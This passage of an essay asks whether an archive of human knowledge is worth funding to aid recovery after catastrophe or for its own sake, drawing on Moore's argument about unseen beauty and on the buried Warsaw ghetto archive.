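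The best reply is that a library, like a survivors' kit, can leave out the most dangerous material. It can also teach what social scientists have learned about keeping the peace, as Wiblin and Christiano suggest. But survivors would find plenty of other books and machines, so leaving out everything risky would slow them down less than the archive's compilers might hope.

The reply is stronger if recovery is in doubt. Raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 92% would more than offset a one-percentage-point increase in danger, provided rebuilt civilizations usually survive. If recovery is nearly certain, as Rodriguez's estimate suggests, a general technical library would do little except speed it up, and the objection is hard to answer.

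### Value without readers

All of this treats the record as a means to something else. In *Estate Planning for Humanity*, Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, suggests a different reason to keep it. A castaway with no hope of rescue might still put a message in a bottle so that someone would one day know who they were and what had happened to them. Hawkins's castaway still hopes for a reader, but a stronger view is that it would be better for the record to exist than not, even if nobody ever found it.

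The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar argument about beauty in 1903. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one would ever see, one beautiful and one hideous, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. A full library on a dead planet might likewise be better than an empty one. MacAskill and colleagues' framework allows for this, because a feature can be valuable in itself as well as for the other good things it promotes.

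The main objection is that nothing can be good unless it is good for someone. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* starts from a version of this view, adding up the welfare of all the beings who ever live. By that standard, an archive that nobody reads is worth nothing. Moore later retreated from his claim about the beautiful world. The idea of intrinsic value also gives a funder no way to tell whether an unread library is worth ten dollars or ten billion.

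A more modest view is that the living owe something to the people who made the record. The group that buried the Warsaw ghetto's archive wanted the world to know what had been done to them. David Graber, a 19-year-old member, left a note with the boxes saying that they were burying what they could not shout to the world. Many people would feel that leaving the boxes to rot would have wronged him, even if historians had learned everything in them from other sources. Someone who counts only welfare can reply that the dead can't benefit, and that the feeling is valuable because it makes living people trust one another. Evidence about archives won't settle this disagreement.

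Whether the record has value of its own makes less difference to spending than one might expect. For a funder who accepts that it does, a measure can be worth paying for even if U is zero, so messages to an empty future look somewhat better. But another copy of something already safe still adds almost nothing, and the tapes still take priority over the tablet in the city.
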